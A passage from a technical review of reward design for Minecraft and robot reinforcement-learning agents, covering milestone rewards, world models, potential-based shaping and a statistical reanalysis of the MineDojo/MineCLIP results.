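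A reward that gave partial credit, for example for connected lines and filled squares, raised performance on FlowFree to 7.9%. On mazes it reached 72.2%, no better than the binary reward. Zhu and colleagues attribute the FlowFree failure to groups without a single success, but that may not fully explain it. Their main experiments used groups of 16, and if every puzzle had the same 2.4% chance of success, about a third of the groups would still contain one. The successes may instead have clustered on a few easy puzzles, leaving none on the hard ones.

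A Minecraft agent faces the same difficulty, because a group of equal rewards produces zero advantage in any task, but the percentages don't carry over. The video model draws a whole solution to a puzzle that doesn't change, while a Minecraft agent takes thousands of actions in a changing world and can ruin its chances early. FlowFree also differs from mazes in more than its starting success rate. The partial credit came from exact rules, so its success is weak evidence for how well partial credit would work from a less exact source, such as a similarity score, a language model that writes reward code, or a learned model of a robot's progress.

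### Human play and a reward for every milestone

Baker and colleagues (2022) used imitation to raise the agent's starting success rate. They collected about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet. The videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers also recorded the keyboard and mouse inputs of hired contractors as they played. A model trained on 1,962 hours of this play learned to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and it got 90.6% of the key presses right. The researchers used this model to label the internet videos with actions, then trained a policy to imitate the players.

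In an hour of play, the policy trained only by imitation made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, the workbench that most tools require, while the contractors made 5.44. But it did chop trees, which an agent that starts from random actions almost never manages because it has to keep hitting the same tree for three seconds to get a log.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on a harder task, making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The agent received a milestone reward for each item on the way to the goal. OpenAI explained in a summary of the project that it did this to make the task tractable.

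| Rewarded item | Number that counts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 8 | 1 for all 8 |
| Planks | 20 | 1 for all 20 |
| Sticks | 16 | 1 for all 16 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1 for all 11 |
| Crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 of each | 1 each |
| Coal | 5 | 2 for all 5 |
| Torches | 16 | 2 for all 16 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4 for all 3 |
| Iron ingots | 3 | 4 for all 3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 |
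| Diamonds | no limit | 8 for every 3 |
| Diamond pickaxes | no limit | 8 each |

This is a series of success checks. Each needs a program that can read the inventory, and someone who knows the game's recipes has to draw up the list. Baker and colleagues worked backwards from the diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds and two sticks, to the iron pickaxe that mines the diamonds, and so on down to logs.

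They trained agents from several starting points, for up to about 1.4 million episodes each:

| Starting policy | Result of training on the milestone rewards |
|---|---|
| Random | Occasional sticks, never reliable logs |
| Imitation of all the videos | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| The same, then more imitation of early-game videos | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
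| The same as the row above, but free to drift from its starting policy | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables only |

Human players with the same goal and time limit got an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, got diamonds in 15%, and reached the final goal in 12%. The trained agent did better than they did on iron pickaxes, roughly as well on diamonds, and much worse on the final goal.

The randomly initialized agent had the same fifteen rewards and still learned almost nothing, so milestones alone were not enough. The second agent got stuck partway through the sequence. It could reach a furnace with iron ore, but Baker and colleagues think it was too unlikely to smelt the ore to discover the reward for the ingot. None of these runs rewarded a pretrained policy only for the diamond pickaxe, so they don't show how much the milestones contributed.

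The last row of the table concerns forgetting. While an agent learns to chop logs, its network can lose skills that have not yet earned a reward, such as crafting a wooden pickaxe. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy. Its weight started at 0.2 and shrank slightly after each round of updates, to around 0.03 at the end. The penalty also leads the agent to explore like a human player, instead of at random, when it has no reason to prefer one action over another.

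Even with fifteen rewards, Baker and colleagues still call the reward sparse. People often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making the iron pickaxe, and the experiment's discount factor of 0.999 reduces a reward that far away to less than 1/20,000 of its value. Milestone rewards can also encourage actions that make later milestones harder to reach. The fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, but this leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the agent needs it to make the next item, the stone pickaxe.

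### Learning inside a predicted world

DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023; journal version 2025) found diamonds without human data. Its central part is a world model, a network that predicts the agent's next observation and reward. The agent gathers experience in the real game, and its policy learns from 16-step sequences that the world model generates. A value function estimates the rewards beyond those 16 steps.

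A world model helps when success is rare. It learns from every episode, including those without reward, because it is trained to predict images as well as rewards. The agent also stores past experience, so unlike PPO it can train on a rare success many times. It still has to explore to reach the first success, because the reward predictor can't learn from a reward that has never occurred.

Hafner and colleagues encourage exploration with a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. The right strength for this bonus depends on the size of the rewards, which differs from task to task, so they divide the returns by their typical range. When rewards are sparse and nearly all returns are 0, that range is close to 0. Dividing by it would magnify meaningless differences until they outweighed the bonus, so the method scales large returns down but never scales small ones up.

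DreamerV3 also used milestone rewards. In each episode, the agent got a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items, from a log to a diamond. Hafner and colleagues report the share of trained agents that discovered each item at least once. By that measure, their agents found diamonds reliably, while the other algorithms they tested got no further than the iron pickaxe. An agent that finds one diamond in thousands of episodes counts as a full success, so the result cannot be compared with the 2022 figure of "almost 20% of episodes". It does show that an agent can find a diamond without imitating people.

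In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 without letting it play the game. Its world model learned from recordings of human play, using about a hundredth as much data as Baker and colleagues had used. A policy then learned to imitate the recorded actions, and a reward model learned to predict the rewards attached to the recordings for each task. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model, with predicted rewards replacing real ones.

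Each imagined sequence starts from a moment in the recordings, so Dreamer 4 can practise a late stage of the diamond task without first getting through the early ones, provided that some player in the recordings got that far. Starting later makes success more likely. In the three-step milk example, an agent that could start next to the cow would succeed 10% of the time instead of 0.1%.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues report a large improvement over the imitation-only agent of 2022. The result shows that an agent can learn the task this way, but it does not mean that Dreamer 4 finds a diamond in most of its games.

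### One final reward after large-scale pretraining

He et al. (December 2025) came closest to a pure success-only reward with CrossHA, an agent built on a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model. In the final stage of training, an episode earned 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not, minus a small penalty for every token the model produced. Milestones earned no reward. The algorithm gave each step of an episode the same credit, based on how the episode ended.

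Before the researchers introduced the success-only reward, the base model had already learned from general images and text, and then from questions and captions about Minecraft. They next trained it to imitate the recorded play from the 2022 project, then rewarded single actions that matched the recording. A fine-tuned MineCLIP helped label the recordings but supplied no reward. After this training, the model could already do many of the tasks some of the time.

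The final training stage used 30 tasks, ten each of mining blocks, crafting items and killing creatures. Afterwards, the agent's average success rate was 68.8% on those tasks and 49.1% on tasks outside the training set. The reported rate across a benchmark of more than 800 tasks was 54.6%. A related agent, which acts by pointing at objects on the screen, averaged 23.4% on the benchmark after imitation alone. Its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning reached 39.4% on the unfamiliar tasks. The gain is large, though the comparison is rough because the task sets differ.

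The exact figures call for some caution. For crafting, He and colleagues report an average success rate of 78.8% but say that the agent completed only 72.7% of the tasks at least once. An average success rate cannot be higher than the share of tasks completed at least once, so the two numbers may come from different sets of tasks or episodes.

The tasks are also much shorter than obtaining a diamond. Typical ones are killing a sheep, chopping down a tree and crafting an enchanting table. CrossHA shows that a single final reward can improve a well-trained agent on tasks of this length. It provides much less evidence about agents that had no such earlier training, such as the one Fan and colleagues trained on success alone for comparison in the MineDojo experiments.

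### What a success check can get wrong

A success-only reward is only as accurate as its check, which may be badly written. If the check asks whether there is milk in the inventory, an agent that starts the episode with milk passes at once. If an agent earns a reward whenever a log enters its inventory, it can keep dropping and picking up the same log unless the number of rewarded logs is capped. Clay and colleagues faced a similar problem with text. Their check looked for the quotation anywhere in the output, which a model could exploit by rambling, so they penalized length.

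Each milestone added to a reward is another condition that can be wrong. Baker and colleagues rewarded the agent for obtaining torches because they light up caves and keep monsters away, and coal because it fuels the furnace. The trained agent rarely placed its torches or burned coal to smelt iron, but sixteen torches still earned it 2 points, half as much as an iron pickaxe.

When a program cannot check for success directly in the game, a learned model has to do it, as MineCLIP does for finding an ocean. The model's mistakes matter most when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 0.1% of its episodes, and the model labels every success correctly but also labels 1% of the failures as successes. In 1,000 episodes there will be about one real success and ten false ones, so about 91% of the rewarded episodes are failures, even though the model is right 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning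 will make the behaviour that triggers these false rewards more common.

Dreamer 4's practice world and rewards are both predictions, so an agent could find a sequence of actions that works in the imagined game but not in the real one. Hafner and colleagues include a penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour, which keeps the policy closer to situations the models were trained on. Zhu and colleagues used a similar penalty with their video model. When they removed it, the model could produce implausible pictures that satisfied parts of the rule-based check.

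Finally, an accurate success check can still reward the agent for succeeding by an unintended route. In the 2022 experiments, the agent with the random start sometimes collected sticks by breaking leaves. This let it earn the reward without learning to get logs or planks, which are part of the planned route and are also needed for later tools. An inventory check also rewards items found in a village chest, since it detects only what the agent has, not how the agent got it. If the route matters, the check has to include it, for example by requiring that the agent craft the item itself.

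## What happens to the best policy when the two rewards are added

Researchers often add the two rewards together, so that the agent has something to learn from before its first success. Fan and colleagues trained their agents this way on all eight of their programmatic tasks. At step t, the combined reward is

$$r_t = R\cdot\mathbb{1}(\text{task completed at step } t) + w\,s_t$$

where R is the success bonus, $s_t$ is the similarity reward and w is its weight. Training favours whichever policy has the highest return under this sum, and that policy may put off completing the task or never complete it.

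### When looking at a cow beats milking it

Suppose, for illustration, that a cow is in view from the start and the weighted similarity reward is 0.2 for every step the agent looks at it. The discount factor is 0.99, an episode lasts 500 steps, and milking the cow ends the episode. An agent that looks at the cow throughout has a return of

$$0.2\,(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{499}) = 0.2 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{500}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 19.9$$

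An agent that looks at the cow for 50 steps and then milks it has a return of

$$0.2 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{50}}{1 - 0.99} + 0.99^{50} R \approx 7.9 + 0.605R$$

Milking is better only if the bonus R exceeds about 20, because milking ends the episode and the agent gives up 0.2 per step, discounted, for the remaining 450 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, later rewards count for more, so the bonus would have to exceed 70.

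If the bonus is below 20, the best policy is to look at the cow for 499 steps and milk it on the last one, because each step of delay earns 0.2 and reduces the bonus by only 1%. But discounting reduces a bonus of 10 to less than 0.07 by the last step, so the agent has hardly any reason to learn to milk at all.

A researcher can raise the bonus or lower the weight. The hand-written milk reward had a success bonus of 200, ten times the threshold in this example. With a bonus of 1, the weight would have to be so low that the agent earned less than 0.01 per step for looking, which would make the guidance weak.

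The threshold also assumes that the agent can milk the cow reliably. If only one attempt in ten worked and the cow ran off for good after a failure, the bonus would have to be about 200 before an attempt was worth more than continuing to look at the cow. An agent that is still learning can therefore be better off looking, even when milking would earn an expert more reward.

The problem is much older than vision-language models. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a simulated bicycle whose rider should travel to a distant goal and gets extra reward for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles. Similarly, if a robot footballer is rewarded for getting the ball, touching it repeatedly can earn more reward than scoring.

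### An added reward that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that removes the conflict without any tuning of the bonus. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and for every move from state s to state s′ add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. Their theorem states that it leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potential. The reason is that almost everything cancels when we add up the extra rewards of an episode with T steps:

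$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first step contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and these terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, so only the first and last terms of the sum remain. If the potential of the final state is zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the episode started. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The argument also works from any later state, so the best action there doesn't change either.

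Suppose the potential is 0.2 when the cow is in view and 0 otherwise. An agent that turns to the cow receives 0.198. It then loses 0.002 for each further step it looks at the cow and 0.2 if it turns away. If it milks the cow, the episode ends, the potential drops to 0, and the agent receives R − 0.2. The discounted shaping rewards sum to exactly zero, whether the agent milks the cow or stares at it until time runs out.

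The cancellation requires the final potential to be zero, including when the agent dies or runs out of time. If a programmer uses the potential of the last view instead, an agent that dies beside the cow at step 50 keeps an extra 0.12, while one that is still looking at step 500 keeps about 0.001. The shaping would then reward an early death in a promising place. The γ in the shaping formula must also equal the γ in the return, or neighbouring terms no longer cancel.

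As a partial converse, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless one knows more about the environment. A particular combination can still be harmless, but the researcher has to check this for each task. In the cow example, a bonus of 25 is enough to make milking the best choice under a plain similarity reward. According to course notes titled *Reward Shaping*, the 1999 result covered only fixed potentials, and Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that vary over time. The extension matters when a model keeps learning the potential during training.

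### What each formula encourages

The formulas built from MineCLIP's probability P differ in how much they reward an agent that never milks the cow. Suppose there are four prompts, so the guessing level is 0.25. P is 0.25 when the agent looks at a hillside and 0.45 when it looks at the cow. The agent starts facing the hillside and can turn to the cow in one step. If P responds immediately to a change of view, the returns over 500 steps are as follows.

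| Reward | Looking throughout | Looking away and back repeatedly | Bonus needed to make milking better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRECT | 19.9 | 10.0 | More than about 20 |
| DELTA | 0.2 | 0.1 | Any, if milking leaves P unchanged |
| DELTA with falls clipped to zero | 0.2 | 10.0 | More than about 10 |
| Rises above the episode's previous maximum | 0.2 | 0.2 | Any |
| Potential-based, with Φ = P − 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Any |

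DIRECT rewards the agent at each step by the amount P exceeds chance, so the agent keeps receiving reward for as long as P stays above chance. With four prompts, the reward can reach 0.75 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the success bonus would have to exceed 75 to guarantee that an agent able to finish the task always does better by finishing it immediately.

DELTA is close to potential-based shaping with P as the potential, but it lacks the factor γ. We can split it into two parts:

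$$P_t - P_{t-1} = \big(\gamma P_t - P_{t-1}\big) + (1 - \gamma)P_t$$

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping. The remaining term is (1 − γ)P per step, or 0.0045 while the agent looks at the cow. Potential-based shaping subtracts this amount at each step when the agent stands still, but DELTA does not. As a result, an agent that finds the cow at the first step and loses it 100 steps later gains 0.2 and then loses only 0.07 after discounting, a net gain of 0.13 for having had the cow in view.

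For the same view, the residue is a hundredth of the reward in DIRECT-Naive, which uses P itself. The residue adds up to at most 1 over an episode, because P cannot exceed 1. A success bonus above 1 therefore always makes finishing the better choice, even if P falls sharply when the agent finishes.

Setting DELTA's reward to zero whenever similarity falls would stop it penalising the agent when the cow wanders off, but it would also let the agent earn 0.2 each time it looks back at the cow, with no loss for looking away. Larger swings in similarity earn more, so the agent has a reason to seek out the worst view as well as the best. The notes *reward shaping* (2021) give the same explanation for a simulated bicycle that did better by riding in a loop than by arriving at its destination, because it was rewarded for progress towards the destination and not penalised for riding away.

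Rewarding only new maxima closes this loophole, but the agent may still take a detour before finishing. If the bonus is 1, a ten-step detour lowers its discounted value by about 0.1, so the agent gains from the detour if a better view raises the maximum by 0.2. The distortion is small because the increases in one episode cannot add up to more than 1. DECKARD's rule gives more than the increase at each new maximum, so its total reward is not held to that limit.

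### A score that depends on the last 16 frames

The theorem assumes the potential depends only on the present state, but MineCLIP scores the last 16 frames. An agent that has just turned from the cow to the hillside still has 15 frames of the cow in its window, so it may keep receiving reward for several steps, while an agent that has been facing the same hillside for longer receives none.

The sum still telescopes, because the terms cancel for any sequence of numbers. The theorem applies if the state includes the last 16 frames. The success check doesn't use those frames, so including them doesn't change which behaviour completes the task best.

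Learning becomes harder because the agent's network receives only the current frame and a few other readings. That input does not show whether a view of the hillside will bring a reward left over from the cow, so the value function's predictions contain errors that more training cannot remove. A reward for new maxima also depends on the highest score so far, which the network does not receive, so the same view of a cow earns a reward only the first time.

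The window does make looking away and back slower. If the agent needed 16 steps to lower the score fully and 16 more to raise it again, it would earn about 0.7 from the clipped difference over the episode instead of 10.

### The same best policy, learned faster or slower

Potential-based rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but they can change how long an agent takes to find it. Many algorithms learn Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given situation. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose Q-values start at the potential. The potential therefore works like a first guess at the Q-values, which saves time if it is good but otherwise has to be unlearned. The Minecraft agents use PPO, which adjusts a policy instead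 of choosing actions by their Q-values, so the equivalence is only a rough guide for them.

The ideal potential is the highest return the agent could still achieve from each state. In a world without chance events, the best action would then always have a shaped reward of 0 and every worse action a negative one, so the agent would learn of a mistake immediately. A similarity score is a much rougher estimate of this return. It can help the agent find the cow, but the agent still has to discover by chance how to use the bucket.

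DELTA distorts the best policy much less than DIRECT, yet in the ablation only DIRECT taught agents to hunt cows. One possible reason is that DIRECT's steady reward, although it encourages staring at the cow, also keeps the agent nearby long enough to attack by chance. The success bonus can then drive further learning.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used potential-based shaping with a learned judge. Their method, VLM-PBRS, does not score a picture against a sentence. It shows a vision-language model two images from the agent's experience and asks which is closer to a written goal, such as "Open a drawer." A small network then learns to give each image a number r, so that the difference between two numbers predicts which image the model prefers. The potential is

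$$\Phi(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state} \\ 0.9\,\sigma(r(s)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the cap of 0.9 ensures that the agent still receives at least 0.1 for that step after shaping. The system asks for 20 new comparisons every 4,000 steps, retrains the network and recalculates the shaping rewards in the stored experience.

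The tests covered seven simulated robot-arm tasks, four at a table and three in a kitchen, with five training runs each. The judges were fairly small, with 16 billion and 8 billion parameters, and each fitted on one GPU. The policy received the exact positions of the robot and the objects, which makes its job easier than that of a Minecraft agent working from images.

Adding the output of the same kind of learned network directly to the success reward worked about as well as using it as a potential on two tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave. On the other three, pressing a button, turning a stove knob and flipping a light switch, it interfered with learning, and agents could settle on worse policies. Agents with the potential-based version learned faster than agents with the success reward alone on all five tasks. On the button task, they also did better than agents with a hand-written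 dense reward, which is not potential-based and can itself lead to a worse policy.

The model's accuracy in comparing images does not explain where direct addition failed. On sample images, the model chose correctly in 54.7% of comparisons for the window, where direct addition worked, and 70.2% for the stove knob, where it didn't. Always choosing the same side would have scored 49.5%. The model did no better than that on the two remaining tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door. Potential-based shaping gave only a slight improvement on those two tasks, but it didn't reduce returns below those of the success-only reward.

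Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a perfect judge and flipped a fixed share of its answers, with 20 runs per setting on the door task. Agents learned faster when the answers were more accurate, and shaping began to speed up learning at about 60% accuracy. When most answers were wrong, agents tended to start out worse than with the success reward alone, because the shaping steered them away from the goal. Even with every answer wrong, they learned the task and eventually did better than agents without shaping.

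The recovery is consistent with the theorem, but the advantage doesn't follow from it. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping made agents explore more, even in the wrong direction. Some of the benefit with a real judge may have the same cause, so faster learning alone doesn't prove that the model's judgments were accurate.

### Keeping some of the intermediate potentials

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) obtained potentials for language-model agents from pretrained models that had no extra training as judges. The agents' tasks were household tasks from ALFWorld and science experiments from ScienceWorld. Seven models correctly identified which of two situations was further along 92.5% of the time on average. They also placed situations on a list of milestones drawn from the task description and one successful expert attempt, and the milestone reached set the potential.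 They chose the right milestone 74.7% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% for guessing.

Their shaping reward includes the factor γ, so an agent that makes no progress pays the small charge that DELTA leaves out. But they then add up the rewards with a smaller discount factor, γρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The potentials after the starting point no longer cancel completely. The potential k steps later stays in the return with the weight

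$$\gamma(1 - \rho)(\gamma\rho)^{k-1}$$

With γ at 0.99 and ρ at 0.9, for example, the potential one step later keeps a weight of about 0.1. The mismatch in DELTA is a side effect of the formula, while Zhao and colleagues introduced theirs on purpose, to make the return depend on when the agent made progress, but the 1999 theorem then no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same. In every configuration they tested, agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents trained by GRPO on the final outcome alone.

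### Potentials from five demonstrations

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, built potentials for robot arms from five demonstrations per task. Their system, FLORA, tracks points on the gripper and the objects, so it works with positions and movements instead of colours and textures. A language model writes a short program that turns these movements into a measure of progress, and a numerical search tunes the program's constants. This takes one to eight hours per task, before the robot begins to practise.

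Xu and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness that they call potential collapse. Suppose a robot lifts an object and drops it at the last moment. Its potential falls back to the starting level, so its shaped return is almost the same as if it had never touched the object. They therefore divided progress into levels, recorded the highest level m that the robot had reached so far, and gave each level its own potential Ψ:

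$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) + \gamma\Psi(m_{t+1}) - \Psi(m_t)$$

This turns a reward for new maxima into potential-based shaping. The highest level, m, depends on the past, so it is added to the state, and the theorem then applies. The second step of the proof shows that enlarging the state doesn't change the best policy for the original task, because the original reward doesn't depend on m.

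Over a complete episode with a final potential of zero, the rewards from the levels also telescope to a constant, so the robot cannot end up with more of them by dropping an object than by never touching it. The levels can help only with the speed and stability of learning. In a comparison on two simulated tasks, the version with levels learned faster and more steadily than ordinary potential-based shaping, which was unstable.

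With FLORA's reward, simulated robots succeeded in 96% of attempts on four simple tasks and 42% on four difficult ones, almost twice the best alternative's rate on the difficult tasks. Xu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm, starting from 5 demonstrations for the two shorter tasks and 20 for unscrewing a light bulb. The table gives successes in 20 attempts. ReWiND is a reward model trained on a large collection of robot recordings as well as the demonstrations.

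| Task and training time | Success-only reward | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box, 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Insert a peg, 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Insert a peg, 60 minutes | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb, 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

ReWiND caught up with FLORA on the two shorter tasks within 40 minutes, so FLORA's advantage there was speed. The two methods differ both in how they measure progress and in how they turn it into reward, so these results don't show how much the potential-based form contributed.

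Xu and colleagues acknowledge a problem with tasks that require the robot to go backwards. If a peg jams, the robot must pull it partway out before trying again, which lowers the potential. They write that this discourages the right recovery. By the theorem, the best policy still includes pulling the peg out, because the robot regains the loss when it moves forward again. But a robot that has not yet discovered how to push the peg back in successfully receives only the penalty. A Minecraft agent would face the same problem if it found a diamond before it had an iron pickaxe, since it would have to leave the diamond and go back for iron.

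## The MineDojo experiments: similarity reward against success-only reward

Agents that Fan and colleagues trained in 2022 with DIRECT and a success reward milked a cow in 64.5% of test episodes, while agents trained with the success reward alone never did. The combined reward worked on this task even though an agent that earns DIRECT's reward at every step may, in theory, earn more by watching the cow than by milking it. The experiments covered eleven other tasks, and the benefit of the similarity reward varied a great deal among them.

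### How the agents trained

The twelve tasks form three groups of four: farm animals, monsters, and creative tasks that have no success check. One agent learned all four tasks in a group. Its input included the written goal, so the same network had to use the bucket when the goal was "milk a cow" and the sword when it was "hunt a cow". All agents learned by PPO with self-imitation. As in the ablation, each success rate comes from only three training runs, with 200 test episodes per run.

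Because hardware was limited, MineDojo trained the animal and creative agents on two tasks first and then on the other two. Between the two stages, it kept the stored good episodes and reset the part of the network that chooses actions.

The starting conditions kept the tasks short. As in the milk task, the agent began every animal task with the animals nearby and the right tool in hand (shears for wool or a diamond sword for hunting). Acting on the wrong animal counted as a failure. Against monsters, the agent had a diamond sword, a shield and a full suit of diamond armour. It fought the zombie pigman in the Nether and the enderman in the End, which are separate from the world where players normally start.

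On the eight tasks with a success check, the MineCLIP agents received the success reward as well as the similarity reward. The experiment therefore compares success alone with success plus similarity, and cannot show whether similarity alone would have been enough. Self-imitation, which favours successful episodes, also used the success check. An agent that mostly stared at the cow but milked it in one episode could keep practising that episode.

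### Results on animals and monsters

The table gives success rates in percent, with the spread between the three runs. The two MineCLIP columns differ in whether the model combines the 16 frames of a clip by attention or by simple averaging.

| Task | Success only | Success + MineCLIP (attention) | Success + MineCLIP (averaging) | Hand-written dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 62.8 ± 40.1 |
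| Shear sheep | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 52.3 ± 33.2 |
| Hunt cow | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 48.3 ± 35.9 |
| Hunt sheep | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 41.9 ± 33.0 |
| Combat spider | 47.8 ± 33.8 | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 87.5 ± 4.6 |
| Combat zombie | 8.8 ± 12.4 | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 49.8 ± 26.9 |
| Combat zombie pigman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 13.6 ± 9.8 |
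| Combat enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 |

Adding the attention version's reward to the success reward raised the average success rate over the eight tasks from about 7% to 37%. Most of the gain came from the two cow tasks. With the success reward alone, agents hunted a cow in about two of 600 test episodes and never milked one.

The success-only reward worked best on the spider task, probably because the spider starts the fight. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) points out that spiders and zombies approach and attack the agent on their own. An agent swinging a diamond sword more or less at random will therefore kill one occasionally, which gives the success reward something to reinforce. A cow doesn't approach the agent, so to milk it with a bucket, the agent has to face it at close range and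 choose "use" from 89 actions.

The results with MineCLIP depend more on the animal than on the action required. The agents did well on both cow tasks and badly on both sheep tasks. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a similarity reward works best when the decisive event is easy to see. Shearing changes how a sheep looks and milking doesn't change how a cow looks, yet the agents did far better at milking.

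If all the animal agents went through the same two training stages, those stages cannot easily explain the pattern either, because agents trained with the hand-written reward learned the sheep tasks almost as well as the cow tasks. The explanation also cannot simply be that the model is unable to recognise sheep, because agents that Jiang and colleagues later trained with the released MineCLIP reached 73.2% on wool and 84.1% on milk.

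### The comparison with hand-written rewards

The hand-written reward for monsters was simpler than those for animals: 5 for every valid hit and 200 for the kill, with no term for distance. MineCLIP computed its reward from only the video and a sentence, without the simulator's internal readings. Fan and colleagues concluded that the MineCLIP reward was nevertheless competitive with the hand-written ones and beat them on three of the eight tasks, by up to 73%.

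The 73% is a relative increase on hunting a cow, from 48.3% to 83.5%, or 35 percentage points. With only three runs per reward, and a spread of 36 points among runs with the hand-written reward, a t-test on this task gives a p-value above 0.2. The 40-point deficit on shearing a sheep is also not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

MineCLIP's three wins over the hand-written reward combine results from two versions of the model. The attention version did better than the hand-written reward on hunting and milking a cow, though by only 1.7 points on milking, and slightly worse on the zombie. The averaging version won on the zombie with 72.3% but failed almost completely on the animals. A researcher who wanted the best result on every task would therefore have to know in advance which version to use, or train agents with both and compare them.

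The milking results also varied widely between runs. If the spread of 37.1 is a standard deviation, two runs at about 91% and one at about 12% would produce it. Other combinations are possible, but because no run can exceed 100%, the worst must have succeeded in about a quarter of its episodes or fewer. The figures for the hand-written reward fit two runs at about 91% and one at 6%. Either reward can apparently teach milking well or fail, depending on chance early in training. The averages of 64.5 and 62.8 give little reason to prefer either.

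Fan and colleagues called the two rewards comparable because a paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.3991. The test takes the difference between the two rewards' results on each task and measures how surprising an average difference that large would be if the true average were zero. A high p-value only means that the experiment did not detect a difference, and an experiment with eight very uneven tasks would miss a large one.

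Agents averaged 37.2% success with MineCLIP's attention version and 44.6% with the hand-written rewards. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the same eight differences, runs from 27 points worse for MineCLIP to 12 points better, so MineCLIP could be substantially worse. The attention version beat the success-only reward by an average of 30 points, and the test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for that comparison. The evidence that the similarity reward helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that it matched a hand-written one.

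Both p-values are probably too small. The test assumes eight independent differences, but the four animal results come from the same three agents, as do the four monster results. A run that went wrong early could therefore lower several results together.

The hand-written rewards are also a limited baseline. Their results on the animal tasks varied by 33 to 40 points between runs, which suggests that a more careful design could have done better. Even if agents trained with MineCLIP scored somewhat lower, it would still be valuable not to have to design a reward for each task.

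### CLIP without Minecraft training

Fan and colleagues also trained agents with rewards from the original CLIP, which had not been trained on their Minecraft videos. These agents scored 0.0% on all eight tasks, including the spider task, which success-only agents completed nearly half the time. Fan and colleagues suggest that Minecraft's creatures look so different from real ones that CLIP's reward was misleading, and worse than no extra reward.

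A misleading similarity reward can do this damage because the agent receives it at every step and starts learning from it immediately. A success-only agent has no reward to learn from until it first kills a spider, so it keeps trying different actions. If a patch of dark ground matches "combat spider" better than a spider does, the agent trained on similarity learns to face the ground, and it may stop attacking before its first success.

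In a separate test, the researchers used CLIP's image encoder to process the visual input of agents that learned by imitation instead of from a reward. These agents milked the cow in 90.0% of episodes and killed the spider in 79.5%, so the encoder must have kept enough information about the scene to act on. This suggests that the reward failed because CLIP matched Minecraft scenes poorly with sentences.

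Fan and colleagues used that test to see how agents cope with unfamiliar surroundings. They varied the weather, lighting and terrain in 27 combinations that the agents had not met in training. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | MineCLIP reward and encoder: familiar → new scenes | Imitation with CLIP encoder: familiar → new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 64.5 → 64.8 | 90.0 → 29.2 |
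| Hunt cow | 83.5 → 55.9 | 72.7 → 16.7 |
| Combat spider | 80.5 → 62.1 | 79.5 → 54.2 |
| Combat zombie | 47.3 → 39.9 | 50.2 → 30.8 |

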